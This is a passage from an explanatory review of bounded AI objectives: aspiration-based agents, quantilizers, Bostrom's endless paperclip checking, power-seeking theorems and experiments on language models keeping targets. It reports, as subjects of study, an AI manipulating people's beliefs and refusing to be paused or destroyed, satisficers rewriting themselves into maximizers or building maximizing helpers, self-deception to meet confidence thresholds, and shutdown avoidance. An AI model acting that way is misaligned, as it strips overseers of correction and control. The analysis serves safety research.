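5. Draw one candidate at random, carry it out, and fit its copy of the set to the state that results.

For example, if the free candidate leads to too few apples, the robot sometimes takes a counterweight that leads to more. Smaller copies let the robot take the free candidate with a higher probability now but leave it less choice later. The designer can set how quickly the copies shrink.

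As long as the model is correct and the triangle touches the aspiration set, the robot's average totals are certain to fall inside the set. The preparation time grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions between states. After that, the time per step is proportional to the number of actions and, for simple aspiration sets, to the fourth power of the number of quantities, d. Dima and colleagues could not prove how long it takes to find the reference policies. In tests on 1,000 random environments for each d from one to eight, the search took fewer than 2d + 1 attempts on average, or fewer than 17 for eight quantities.

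A running time proportional to the number of transitions can still be far too long. An orchard with 100 apples, each picked or unpicked, has about 10³⁰ states. Dima and colleagues suggest learning the reference policies instead of calculating them, and report promising early results for a single quantity. The guarantee would then depend on how accurate the learned values are.

The quantities can also be probabilities. The owner could ask for at least a 95% chance that the basket holds ten apples and at most a 1% chance of a broken branch. A robot that has reached 95% gains nothing more by recounting. If she asks for at least ten apples on average, the robot starts out as a satisficer. But the aspiration set can shrink during the day, and if its upper end falls below the highest achievable average, the robot can no longer maximize.

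### Giving the freedom to safety criteria

Dima and colleagues suggest using the freedom to choose among candidates to make the agent safer. Their criteria include how much the total varies from run to run and how far the agent departs from a default policy, which could be learned by watching people.

A third criterion, disordering potential, measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried, or if it malfunctioned. When nothing is random, it is the logarithm of the number of courses that events could take. A robot with two steps left and three possible actions at each has 3 × 3 = 9 possible courses, which gives ln 9 = 2.2. If taking the key to the tool shed gives it five actions at each step, the number of courses rises to 25 and the measure to 3.2. The criterion therefore counts against taking the key, whether the tools in the shed are dangerous or harmless.

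It is easy to choose a criterion that backfires. Heitzig's group tried two rules meant to prevent extreme actions, using the case of an agent that has to end the week with 14 apples and can pick or eat up to six a day.

| Rule | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 | Day 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the target near the middle of the achievable range | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
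| Keep each day's change small | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

Under the first rule, the agent immediately picks as many apples as it can. Under the second, it delays until it has to pick as many as it can. When the two rules are added together, the agent still picks six apples on the first day. Both rules account for only the next step, so the group turned to measures such as disordering potential that include later steps.

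Strictly minimizing any such measure would bring back Goodhart's law, with a safety score as the proxy. Dima and colleagues therefore recommend a softer rule, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(−β · loss). The loss is the action's score on the safety criteria, where lower is better, and β determines how strongly it counts. But this rule is sensitive to the number of bad options. If β = 3 and the agent can choose between a good action with a loss of 0 and a bad one with a loss of 1, it takes the bad action about 5% of the time. If there are a hundred such bad actions and one good one, it takes a bad one 83% of the time.

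An agent's safety therefore depends heavily on the safety criteria. A critic of the project pointed out that an AI wanting only a few trillion paperclips could still come into deadly conflict with people who might switch it off. A member of the project agreed that a target isn't enough, but said it may be one necessary ingredient. The member thought a safe system would also have to refuse tasks that conflict with other people's goals, and should choose its plans by explicit criteria, including measures of how much power the agent gains.

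Designers can give a maximizer the same criteria, as penalties subtracted from its reward, but a target also limits what the agent can gain by ignoring them. For a maximizer, enough extra apples will outweigh any fixed penalty for a broken branch, whereas a robot with a target of ten gains nothing from the extra apples. This limit helps only if there is a safe way to get ten apples and the criteria distinguish it from unsafe ones.

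More recent papers make a measure of people's power the objective itself. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), the AI system has no external reward. It favours actions that increase people's power more, without always taking the best one. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) builds such a measure in stages, starting with how well each person could achieve various goals. It combines these into a figure for that person's power, then combines the figures across people and over time.

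This objective is a softened form of maximization, not a target, because no level counts as enough. The 2025 paper argues, from simple situations and a grid-world experiment, that the objective might be safer than maximizing an external reward. But it lists worrying side effects, including that the AI system may manipulate people's beliefs and sometimes refuse to let people pause or destroy it. The paper leaves open whether these effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase people's total power. It calls for independent teams to look for failures.

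### Choosing from the top fraction of trusted actions

A quantilizer limits optimization without a numerical target. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes this design by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. The design needs a distribution of actions, γ, that people have reason to trust, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by their likelihood. The agent ranks these actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random, in proportion to γ.

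The design protects against harms that the score leaves out. Restricting the choice to a fraction q multiplies the probability of each remaining action by 1/q and reduces all the others to zero. If c(a) is the harm that action a does, and harm is never negative, then

expected harm = Σ P(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a) · c(a)

where P(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. With q = 0.1, the expected harm is at most 10 times what it would be if the agent simply drew from γ. The bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful.

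For example, human apple pickers might produce 10,000 equally likely plans, with yields spread evenly between 0 and 20 apples. Ten of the plans do €10,000 of damage each, so a plan drawn at random does €10 of damage on average. In the worst case, those ten plans have the ten highest yields.

| Fraction q | Plans to choose from | Average yield | Chance of a harmful plan | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
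| 1 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% | €10 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 19 | 1% | €100 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 19.9 | 10% | €1,000 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 19.99 | 100% | €10,000 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first step. Going from the top tenth to the top hundredth adds less than one apple and multiplies the expected damage by ten. If the designer suspects that the harmful plans are at the very top, the agent could skip the best 1% and choose from the next 9%. If the designer is right, the agent would average 18.9 apples and avoid all the damage. But if the harmful plans were in that 9%, the expected damage would be about €111, slightly more than with the full top tenth.

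Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same protection gets a higher expected score. The bound must hold even if all the harm comes from a single action, whichever it is, so the agent cannot take any action with more than 1/q times its probability under γ. Within that limit, the agent maximizes its expected score by giving the highest-ranked actions as much probability as it can, which is what a quantilizer does.

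The algorithm of Dima and colleagues guarantees the averages of quantities the designer has listed, but not a limit on harm that isn't on the list. A quantilizer limits unlisted harm but doesn't guarantee any particular number of apples.

### What the trusted distribution has to provide

The bound's usefulness depends on γ. If people cause a catastrophe once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 might cause one in a thousand. The top fraction of γ must also contain good enough actions, since the agent never takes actions with zero probability under γ. MIRI notes that quantilizers also do poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected scores.

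Repeated decisions weaken the protection as well. Suppose a disaster requires three separate steps, and a person takes each with a probability of 1%, causing the disaster once in a million attempts. An agent that quantilizes each step with q = 0.1 may take each with a probability of 10%, causing it once in a thousand. To restore the original bound, the agent would have to rank complete plans instead of single steps. But with ten possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ plans, too many to rank one by one.

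It isn't obvious where a designer would get γ. One candidate is a generative model, such as a language model trained on human writing. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that this gives up the formal limit on how much worse the agent's actions can be than normal human actions. Drawing on the actions of very capable agents also adds risk, since some of them may be deceptive. To choose from the top 1%, the agent must generate about 100 options for each one it uses, which is a lot of computation for a small gain. A larger model trained for longer would probably be more competitive, according to the essay.

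A reader replied that quantilizers were meant to be safer than other kinds of AI system when the distribution is safe and the task needs only mild selection, and were never meant to make generative models safer. LessWrong's *Quantilization* reference page, last edited in December 2024, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design that people could build.

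## Which kinds of target limit resource use when the agent is uncertain?

An agent that can't be sure it has reached its target may never stop checking. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) described an agent that maximizes expected utility and whose only final goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use spare resources to test repeatedly whether there really are 32 and whether each one meets the specification. Each round of tests would add less expected utility than the one before, but if no other action had a higher expected utility, the agent would keep testing and keep acquiring resources for more tests.

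Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* makes the same argument about a million paperclips, but both versions have conditions. The 2012 version applies only if acquiring more resources has no relevant downside for the agent. The book's version does not apply to agents with a special kind of motivation system or to goals that penalize very wide-ranging effects on the world.

### What stops the checking?

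Suppose there is a 5% chance that the agent has made a mistake with its paperclips. If there is a mistake, each check finds and fixes it with probability 0.9, independently of the other checks. After n checks, the chance that a mistake remains is 0.05 × 0.1ⁿ.

| Checks | Chance that a mistake remains | Success probability added by the latest check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | |
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.045 |
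| 2 | 0.05% | 0.0045 |
| 3 | 0.005% | 0.00045 |
| 4 | 0.0005% | 0.000045 |

If checks carry no penalty, an agent that maximizes its chance of success never stops checking, because the last column never reaches zero. An agent whose target is a 99% chance of success stops after one check, at 99.5%. If success is worth 1 and each check carries a penalty of 0.001, a maximizer stops after two checks, because the penalty for a third would be larger than the gain. These figures are averages calculated before any checking. An agent whose first check finds nothing wrong puts the remaining chance of a mistake at 0.52% instead of 0.5%, but makes the same decisions.

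All three agents have the same target of 32 paperclips. The confidence threshold or the price, rather than the finite target, limits how much they check.

A price limits resource use only while it stays well above zero. In this example, each tenfold cut in the price adds one check, so the agent stops after five checks at a price of 0.000001 and never stops if there is no price. A designer who wants a firm limit therefore has to write the price into the objective rather than rely on the cost of electricity.

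A confidence threshold has a different weakness, which is that the agent may never reach it. Suppose two of the five percentage points of doubt come from a possible misunderstanding about what counts as a paperclip, which no recount can reveal. The agent's confidence then approaches 98% but never reaches the 99% threshold, so it checks forever. The agent that is penalized 0.001 per check still stops after two, because the third check would add only 0.00027.

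An upper limit on the number of checks avoids both problems, but sometimes makes the agent stop too early. A deadline is a looser limit, because an agent that controls a thousand computers can do a thousand times as much checking in the same time.

The LessWrong essay *A Little Puzzle about Termination* considers another possible problem with thresholds. An agent that needs to be 99% certain might have to check whether it is, then check that check, and so on. According to the essay, the agent only has to be 99% certain, not to know that it is. Similarly, a thermostat switches off when its reading reaches the setpoint, without first checking what the reading is.

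A commenter on the essay pointed out that it matters where the designer puts the threshold. The program can end the run when the agent's confidence passes 99%. If the designer instead rewards the agent for being 99% confident, the agent benefits from becoming confident by any means, including self-deception. Metoyer's agents had a similar opportunity when they could reset their needs with a button.

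### Learning which option is good enough

An agent may also be unsure which of its options will meet the target. Researchers study this with bandit problems, such as the lever task that Heitzig's group used, in which an agent can learn an option's reward only by trying it.

Suppose the orchard robot picks from one of three trees each day. Their average yields are 4, 7 and 8 apples, but the yield varies from day to day and the robot doesn't know the averages. The usual measure of performance is regret, the total amount by which the chosen options fall short of the best one on average. Feng, Ma and Zhu (2025), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, use a measure called satisficing regret, which counts only shortfalls from an aspiration level S:

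satisficing regret = E[Σ max(S − r(Xₜ), 0)]

Here Xₜ is the option chosen at time t and r(Xₜ) is its average reward. With an aspiration level of 6, the trees compare as follows.

| Average yield of the tree | Regret per visit | Satisficing regret per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

A maximizer that knows nothing about the rewards in advance can't keep its regret below a fixed limit. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi note in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) that regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of trials. The 8-apple tree may have produced unusually few apples one week, so the robot has to revisit trees that look worse. A mistake that lasts for T days loses the robot a number of apples proportional to T, so it needs to reduce the chance of such a mistake to about 1 in T. To do that, it has to visit each worse tree a number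 of times that grows with log T.

A satisficer doesn't have to find out whether the 7-apple tree is the best one. Feng and colleagues prove that if some option is better than the aspiration level, the expected satisficing regret can stay below a constant, however long the agent runs. Their algorithm, SELECT, works in rounds. With a search method whose own regret grows like √T, round i has these steps:

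1. Run the search method, which can be an ordinary maximizing algorithm, for 4ⁱ trials. Pick one of those trials at random and take its option as the candidate.
2. Try the candidate another 4ⁱ times.
3. Keep choosing the candidate as long as a cautious estimate of its average stays at or above S. If the estimate falls below S, start the next round.

The cautious estimate is the observed average minus √(4 log n / n), where n is the number of trials since step 2 began. If the random variation is about one apple, the robot subtracts 0.43 apples after 100 visits and 0.06 after 10,000. A tree that averages 7 apples can therefore pass a test at 6 quite early, while one that averages 6.1 needs thousands of visits.

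The proof weighs the cost of each round against the chance that the agent needs another. Apart from slowly growing factors, the maximum satisficing regret doubles with each round. But the search also becomes more accurate, and once its error is small compared with the gap between the best option and S, the chance that a round ever ends is at most one in four. If the first such round costs C, the expected cost from then on is at most about

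C · (1 + 2 × ¼ + 4 × 1/16 + …) = 2C

The number of trials doesn't appear in this sum, so the bound stays the same however long the agent runs.

The theorem assumes that the average rewards don't change, that extreme random variation is rare, and that the search method's regret grows more slowly than the number of trials. The constant also grows as the gap shrinks. If the robot's aspiration level were 7.9 instead of 6, the gap would shrink from 2 apples to 0.1 and the bound would be roughly 20 times as large. An earlier algorithm from Michel and colleagues (2023) also achieved constant satisficing regret for a finite number of options, but its bound depends on how far the best unsatisfactory option falls below the aspiration level. That bound becomes useless when an agent can choose any point on a continuous scale, such as the height of a ladder, because some options may fall short by almost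 nothing.

The robot can't test the trees for a while and then commit to one forever. If it had a 1% chance of settling on the 4-apple tree, it would lose an average of 0.02 apples a day for as long as it ran. SELECT therefore never stops monitoring its choice. This monitoring uses no extra resources, because each visit to pick apples is also a test. Recounting finished paperclips, by contrast, uses resources without producing anything.

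If no tree qualifies, the guarantee no longer holds. With an aspiration level of 9, every visit falls at least one apple short, so the total shortfall grows at least in proportion to the number of visits. SELECT keeps searching in new and longer rounds, as a maximizer would. Feng and colleagues prove that its ordinary regret is then no worse, up to logarithmic factors, than that of the maximizing algorithm it uses to search.

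Tamatsukuri and Takahashi analyse a simpler rule. If the agent has tried option i nᵢ times, with an average reward of Eᵢ and an aspiration level of R, it picks the option with the highest

nᵢ · (Eᵢ − R)

Suppose one option has paid off 40% of the time in seven trials and another 60% of the time in two. With an aspiration level of 70%, their scores are −2.1 and −0.2, so the agent tries the less familiar option. With a level of 30%, the scores are 0.7 and 0.6, so it stays with the more familiar one. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi prove that the agent eventually always chooses a satisfactory option if there is one. They also argue that its ordinary regret stays finite if the level is halfway between the payoff rates of the best and second-best options. This derivation uses approximations, which they checked with simulations. Setting such a level also requires knowing something about the rewards in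 advance.

When no option is satisfactory, this rule works less well than SELECT. Every trial lowers the chosen option's score on average, so the agent keeps rotating among all the options. For example, if three options pay off 40%, 60% and 80% of the time and the aspiration level is 90%, the agent spends about 13%, 22% and 65% of its trials on them. A maximizing learner would eventually choose the 80% option almost every time.

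These theorems limit how much an agent loses by trying options that are not good enough, but not how many apples it picks.

### Could a satisficer turn itself into a maximizer?

An agent that can rewrite its own program could also reach its aspiration level by turning itself into a maximiser, as Stuart Armstrong described in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). Armstrong's satisficer accepts any action whose expected utility reaches a certain level. If that level is nine paperclips, for example, it is satisfied once it is 90% sure of having made ten, so it doesn't need to keep recounting them.

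But suppose this agent's plan for making the paperclips is complicated and rewriting itself is easy. For any utility function U,

E[U if the agent maximizes U] ≥ E[U if the agent satisfices U]

because a maximizer can do anything the satisficer would have done and will do something better if it can. The exception is when others punish the agent for being a maximizer. So if the satisficer's plan would reach the level, becoming a maximizer would reach it too. Armstrong concluded that satisficers are probably as dangerous as maximizers unless their designers find a very reliable way to rule this out.

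The inequality shows that becoming a maximizer is acceptable to the satisficer, but not that the satisficer prefers it. If remaining a satisficer also meets the aspiration level, the outcome depends on how the agent chooses among acceptable options. An agent whose rule favours doing nothing would not change its program.

A commenter found a case where a satisficer can meet its aspiration level only by rewriting itself as a maximizer. A game-show contestant with an aspiration level of nine paperclips gets eight if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, the host offers her nine, which she can refuse to get ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so her expectation before the toss is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her level. Becoming a maximizer would raise her expectation to exactly 9, because she would then refuse the nine and get ten.

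She could also reach 9 without any rewriting, by choosing a complete strategy before the toss and sticking to it. Armstrong concluded that such a satisficer would often act like a maximizer anyway. Another commenter replied that this happens only when a single strategy meets the level. When several do, the agent can still choose among them by its usual rule.

Another approach is to cap the score itself. Armstrong's agent accepts any option where the average number of paperclips, E[N], is at least 9, so it would accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, which averages 10. An agent that maximizes E[min(N, 9)], where paperclips beyond the ninth count for nothing, would reject that gamble. It also has no reason to rewrite itself in the game show, because a tenth paperclip adds nothing and its score is 8.5 either way. However, it is still a maximizer, so the checking problem returns unless checking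 is penalized.

The commenters also discussed a two-sided target, such as an expected number of paperclips between 8 and 11. An agent with this target would object to becoming a paperclip maximizer, which would make too many. But the target constrains only the average, so the agent could still toss a weighted coin to decide whether to become one.

Requiring the agent to remain satisfied could make matters worse. Armstrong pointed out that an agent that must never let its expected utility fall below the target would blind itself or switch itself off after reaching it, so that no new evidence could lower its expected utility.

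The agent could also leave its own program unchanged and build a helper that maximizes. A reader raised the same danger about Pihlakas's homeostatic agents. A commenter on *A Little Puzzle about Termination* suggested penalizing the agent for the resources used by any agents that act on its behalf. This would remove the advantage of a helper, as long as the agent's predictions include what the helper does after finishing the original task.

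Armstrong's objection therefore applies most strongly to agents that can easily rewrite themselves and are below their aspiration level. For other satisficers, it shows that the aspiration level does not rule out becoming a maximizer, so the designer has to prevent this in some other way.

### More ways to survive than to die

Satisficers may seek power even if they never rewrite themselves. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) reach this conclusion by counting outcomes. They use a simplified Pac-Man game with three possible endings. Pac-Man can go left and be killed by a ghost, or go right and finish with either a cherry or an apple. Going right counts as seeking power because it leaves two endings possible instead of one.

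Suppose the three endings have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six possible orders, and the ghost ending has each utility in two of them. A maximizer takes the ending worth 10. Turner and Tadepalli's satisficer picks uniformly at random among the endings at or above a threshold, here 3.

| Utility of the ghost ending | Maximizer's chance of survival | Satisficer's chance of survival |
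|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | ½ |
| 5 | 1 | ½ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | ⅔ | ⅔ |

Whenever an order makes the maximizer choose death, swapping the ghost's utility with that of either fruit makes it choose survival. Turner and Tadepalli call a decision procedure retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it in this way. They prove that, for such procedures, if the larger group of outcomes contains n copies of the smaller one, at least n times as many settings favour the larger group as favour the smaller. The satisficer easily qualifies as retargetable, because none of its six orders makes death more likely than survival.

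The theorem also covers agents that minimize utility or follow any other rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available outcomes. Even choosing an ending at random gives the same two-thirds chance of survival. An aspiration level therefore doesn't remove the tendency, though it doesn't strengthen it in this example.

These agents are assumed to be able to bring about whichever outcome they choose. Turner and Tadepalli compare choosing a random outcome to driving to a random destination, not to turning the steering wheel at random. Bringing about a chosen outcome requires competence. DQN, for example, never learned to leave the first room of the game Montezuma's Revenge, so changing its reward could not send it elsewhere. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will be more retargetable and will therefore tend more strongly to seek power.

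The result applies to quantities as well. Suppose the robot can finish with any number of apples from 0 to 10,000 and picks at random among the numbers from 10 up. It would bring home 5,005 apples on average, and about twice as many from an orchard twice the size. The theorem doesn't cover Simon's rule of taking the first acceptable option, because the choice then depends on the order of the plans as well as their utility. It also doesn't cover a quantilizer that starts from human behaviour, because it requires quantilizers to start with every outcome equally likely.

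Turner and Tadepalli say they have not proved that people will build AI systems that seek power over the world. Their results may not apply, or may not be worrying, if an agent shares human interests, if its decisions are not retargetable, or if changing its settings redirects its immediate actions but not the final outcomes.

### Does counting outcomes predict behaviour?

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that such theorems don't support predictions of catastrophe. Thorstad mainly discusses a 2021 theorem by Turner and colleagues about optimal policies, but expects many of the criticisms to apply to later versions.

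One criticism is that something can be useful for a goal without being worth pursuing whatever the consequences. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad also cares about fairness and other people's welfare and wouldn't rob a bank to get it. An argument that agents would cause a catastrophe has to show that they would value power enough to accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity, not just that they prefer to keep some options open.

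Another criticism concerns how to count outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing an agent's single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, from which the agent can never escape. In the Pac-Man example, the ghost could send Pac-Man to any of ten dreams. If all twelve endings have different utilities in a random order, the best one is a dream ten times out of twelve, so most maximizers would now let the ghost catch them. If real agents would behave this way, designers could easily keep them from avoiding shutdown by replacing it with Dreamland. If they would instead treat the dreams as practically the same as being switched off, then we can't predict much about what agents will do from the number of states.

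Thorstad also objects that rearranging an agent's values doesn't show how the agent will behave or what values it might easily have had. A person who assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her would behave very differently if those values were swapped. But the person's upbringing did not make the swapped values equally likely, and neither would reasonable training for an AI system.

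This last objection is weaker against a satisficer that chooses at random. If 990 of its 1,000 acceptable outcomes require taking over the orchard, it takes over the orchard 99% of the time, whatever values other agents have. The Dreamland objection still applies, because adding thousands of harmless acceptable outcomes would lower that percentage. The designer can also avoid the problem by not having the agent choose at random.

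*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) partly defends the idea that power is useful for most goals. Suppose one key opens a shed with a ladder and a basket, while another opens a shed with both of those and a cart. If the keys are otherwise equal, the second is at least as good whatever the agent wants to do. But if one shed has only a ladder and the other only a cart, we can't tell which key gives more useful power without knowing the agent's goals. Tarsney proves that many choices are like this, so we often can't predict what an agent will do from the fact that power is useful. We can predict this more reliably when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which would give it almost every option that the alternatives offer.

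Tarsney's model covers only agents that maximize expected utility, and an aspiration level can change the result. A robot that is certain to get its ten apples without the cart gains nothing from the second key. Suppose instead that its chance without the cart is only 95%. A robot that maximizes its chance of getting the apples will take the key if using the cart would raise that chance. A robot that accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance doesn't need the key, but may still take it unless its rule for choosing among acceptable plans also takes resource use into account.

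### How the objectives compare

The table assumes that effort and checks have no price and no limit unless the row includes one.

| Objective | Quantity acquired | Effort and checking | Risk taken | If the target is unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize the expected amount | As much as the agent can get | Continues as long as it adds anything | Any gamble that raises the average | There is no target |
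| Take the first option that meets an aspiration level | At least the level, with no upper limit | Stops at the first acceptable option | Depends on whether the level applies to every outcome or the average | Searches forever unless the level falls |
| Maximize the chance of getting at least a set amount | No upper limit | Never stops checking | Bold gambles when behind and the odds are poor | All actions tie if the chance is zero |
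| Maximize the chance of having an exact amount | The exact amount, apart from mistakes and spares | Never stops checking | Also gambles when behind | All actions tie if the chance is zero |
| Get an exact amount, and stop at 99% confidence | The exact amount in at least 99% of cases, if the agent judges its confidence correctly | Stops at the threshold | Up to a 1% chance of missing the target, with no limit on other harm | Keeps trying and checking |
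| Get an exact amount, with a price on effort and checks | The exact amount, if it is worth the effort | Stops when the next step costs more than it adds | No limit on harm that has no price | Gives up if trying isn't worth the price |
| Hold a setpoint with integral control | Limited at any one time, but the total grows with losses | As much as disturbances require | Can overshoot or oscillate if readings are late | Runs at its limit and may suffer windup |
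| Learn from a homeostatic reward | Close to the setpoint if learning succeeds, but the total grows as needs recur | No fixed limit | May learn to tamper with its own needs | May neglect other needs |
| Meet an expectation target | Fixed on average, but single runs can vary widely | Limited only if effort is one of the target quantities | Any gamble with the right average | May get as close as it can, like a maximizer or minimizer |
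| Reach a goal state as soon as possible | Whatever makes success likelier or quicker | Continues as long as it improves the chance or speed | May take a risky shortcut to save time | Receives no reward to learn from |
| Imitate runs that earned a requested return | Close to the request if luck plays little part | Similar to the recorded runs | May copy gambles that paid off by luck | Results may drop sharply |
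| Stay under a ceiling while pursuing another objective | Never above the ceiling | Limited only if the ceiling covers it | Depends on the other objective | Doing nothing usually satisfies the ceiling |
| Choose from the top fraction q of trusted actions | Similar to the best trusted actions | Must generate and rank many options, but the chosen action comes from the trusted set | Expected harm at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution | There is no target |

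## Do language models keep to a target they are told to hold?

The properties of an objective matter only if the agent pursues it. People usually give a language model its target in written instructions, called a prompt. The model produces each action by continuing the text so far, which includes the prompt, its earlier actions and their results. It has no programmed error-correcting loop, so only experiments can show whether it keeps to the target.

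Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in four simple text simulations. Each model played each simulation ten times, with 100 steps per run. At every step, the model received the full history, including its rewards, and replied with one or two whole numbers.

In one simulation, two language models each had to keep a single level near a setpoint by choosing how many potatoes to eat. Random changes lowered the level by about one unit a step on average. A model earned one point for each potato, but whenever the level was more than ten units from the setpoint, it lost ten points for every unit of deviation. Both models mostly kept the level near the setpoint, and they ate nothing when it was too high.

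Another simulation had two independent levels, A and B, each with a setpoint of 100. Both models repeatedly drove one level far past its setpoint. The table shows GPT-4o mini's worst published run, with points calculated from the reward formulas.

| Step | Added to A | Added to B | A compared with setpoint | B compared with setpoint | Points for consuming B | Penalty for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
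| 3 | 0 | 0 | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | −2 | +24 | 10 | 240 |
| 31 | 0 | 15 | +6 | +309 | 15 | 3,090 |
| 44 | 0 | 75 | +1 | +871 | 75 | 8,710 |
| 99 | 0 | 325 | −6 | +10,984 | 325 | 109,840 |
| 100 | 6 | 0 | +3 | +10,978 | 0 | 109,780 |

The model kept A close to its setpoint throughout, and occasionally stopped adding to B for a step to top up A. It could lower B only by waiting. At step 10, about 14 steps of waiting would have brought B back within ten units of its setpoint, but by the end it would have taken about 11,000.

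In another run, GPT-4o mini held both levels roughly on target for 41 steps, then added to B at almost every step and finished 227 units too high. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report that models usually don't recover once they start to fail in this way (*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, an online write-up of the same experiments).

The other two simulations had no setpoint but rewarded moderation. In one, the model harvested potatoes that grew back faster if it left more of them. Claude 3.5 Haiku took too many. GPT-4o mini let the stock reach its maximum of 20 but then settled into a repeating cycle of harvesting two, three and four potatoes, although it could have taken five at every step without reducing the stock.

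In the last simulation, the model could add up to ten units at each step, split between two totals, and each extra unit earned fewer points as its total grew. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all ten units into the same total from step 11 onwards. By step 100, adding ten more units to that total earned 0.9 points, while adding them to the other would have earned 6.3. Adding a sentence about the benefits of balance to the prompt improved the results but did not prevent all such failures.

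### What the simulations can show

The set-up makes the failures with two levels hard to interpret. The prompt mentions a target value but includes no instruction to hold it. It ends with an instruction to "optimise for the best rewards", and one of those rewards grows with consumption. Pihlakas and Kuriakose listed the rewards separately and gave no total, so adding to B kept raising one of the model's scores. It was still a bad mistake, since each extra unit earned one point and lost at least ten. The same consumption reward also did little harm when there was only one level to control. But a cleaner test would give no reward for consumption and instruct the model to keep both levels at 100.

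We also don't know how common the failures were, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose published excerpts from failed runs but no failure rates. According to the write-up, failures start at different steps and can affect either level, so averages hide them. A count of failed runs would avoid that problem, and readers could make one from the raw logs. The February 2026 revision of the paper still covers only these two models, both now superseded, so we can't tell from it how well current models would do.

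Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations, none of which they tested:

- A model may copy the pattern of its own recent replies instead of following its instructions.
- It may fall back on maximizing when it is uncertain, because maximizing is the usual assumption in reinforcement learning.
- Its training may have added different rewards together, which can make it worthwhile to pursue one objective and neglect the rest.
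- A long, repetitive task may gradually change the model's internal state, with effects that resemble stress or boredom in people.

Copying explains the worst run well. From step 31, GPT-4o mini added 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35 units to B, as if it were continuing a number sequence. Food was unlimited, so a model maximizing consumption could have added a million units at once. Copying explains the 227-unit run less well, because the additions there rose and fell between about 3 and 10.

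### Returning to an earlier goal

Evidence for copying also comes from a test of whether models return to their original goal after a temporary one. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The main goal was to minimize the emissions of the companies in the fund, but each model first had to pursue profit until the fund reached a stated value, such as $5 billion. The model then had to detect that the fund had reached this value, sell the high-emission stocks and buy low-emission ones.

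Arike and colleagues compared each run with one that had no temporary goal. If a model put 80% of its budget into low-emission stocks in the comparison run but only 60% after the profit phase, it got a drift score of 0.2. A separate score measured how many high-emission stocks the model failed to sell.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four, never drifted in what it bought across 240 runs, even after pursuing profit for 64 steps. In the hardest conditions, it kept slightly too many of the old stocks. Claude 3.5 Haiku also bought the right stocks when not pressed to do otherwise, but the longer it had pursued profit, the more of the wrong ones it kept. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps.

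To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with meaningless text of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. They then kept the messages to the model but replaced its own replies with random strings. The more of these strings a model saw, the worse it did afterwards, which suggests it was copying its apparent earlier behaviour. The models that drifted most in the original test also tended to do worst here, but most of these correlations were not statistically significant.

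A model's own record may also help it keep to its goal. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's profit phase than from its own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made some wrong purchases after taking over from GPT-4o mini. These differences were usually too small to rule out chance.

The wording of the goal mattered too. In tests without a temporary goal, the models read emails and news articles arguing for a different goal from the one in their prompt. When their assigned goal was profit, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Most of this drift disappeared when the prompt called profit their "one and only goal". But in the tests with a temporary goal, three of the four models drifted substantially even though the wording was always similarly strong.

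Arike and colleagues advise against using their test to compare future models, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet already found it too easy.

### Setting a goal compared with maximizing

Neither experiment compares a target with an instruction to maximize. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to making this comparison. In each round of its investment game, six small or older models could leave or choose one of three gambles, all of which lost money on average. Some prompts told the model to maximize its reward, some asked it to set its own goal, some did both and some did neither. The models played 2,400 games with each type of prompt.

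| Prompt | Games ending in bankruptcy | Choices of the riskiest gamble | Games in which the model raised its goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request to set a goal, with or without an instruction to maximize | about 19% | 26–32% | 11–17% |
| Request to set a goal, with or without an instruction to maximize | about 36% | 38–42% | 48–50% |

The instruction to maximize made almost no difference to bankruptcies. It also did not make the models maximize, since an agent that maximized its expected money would have left at once and never gone bankrupt.

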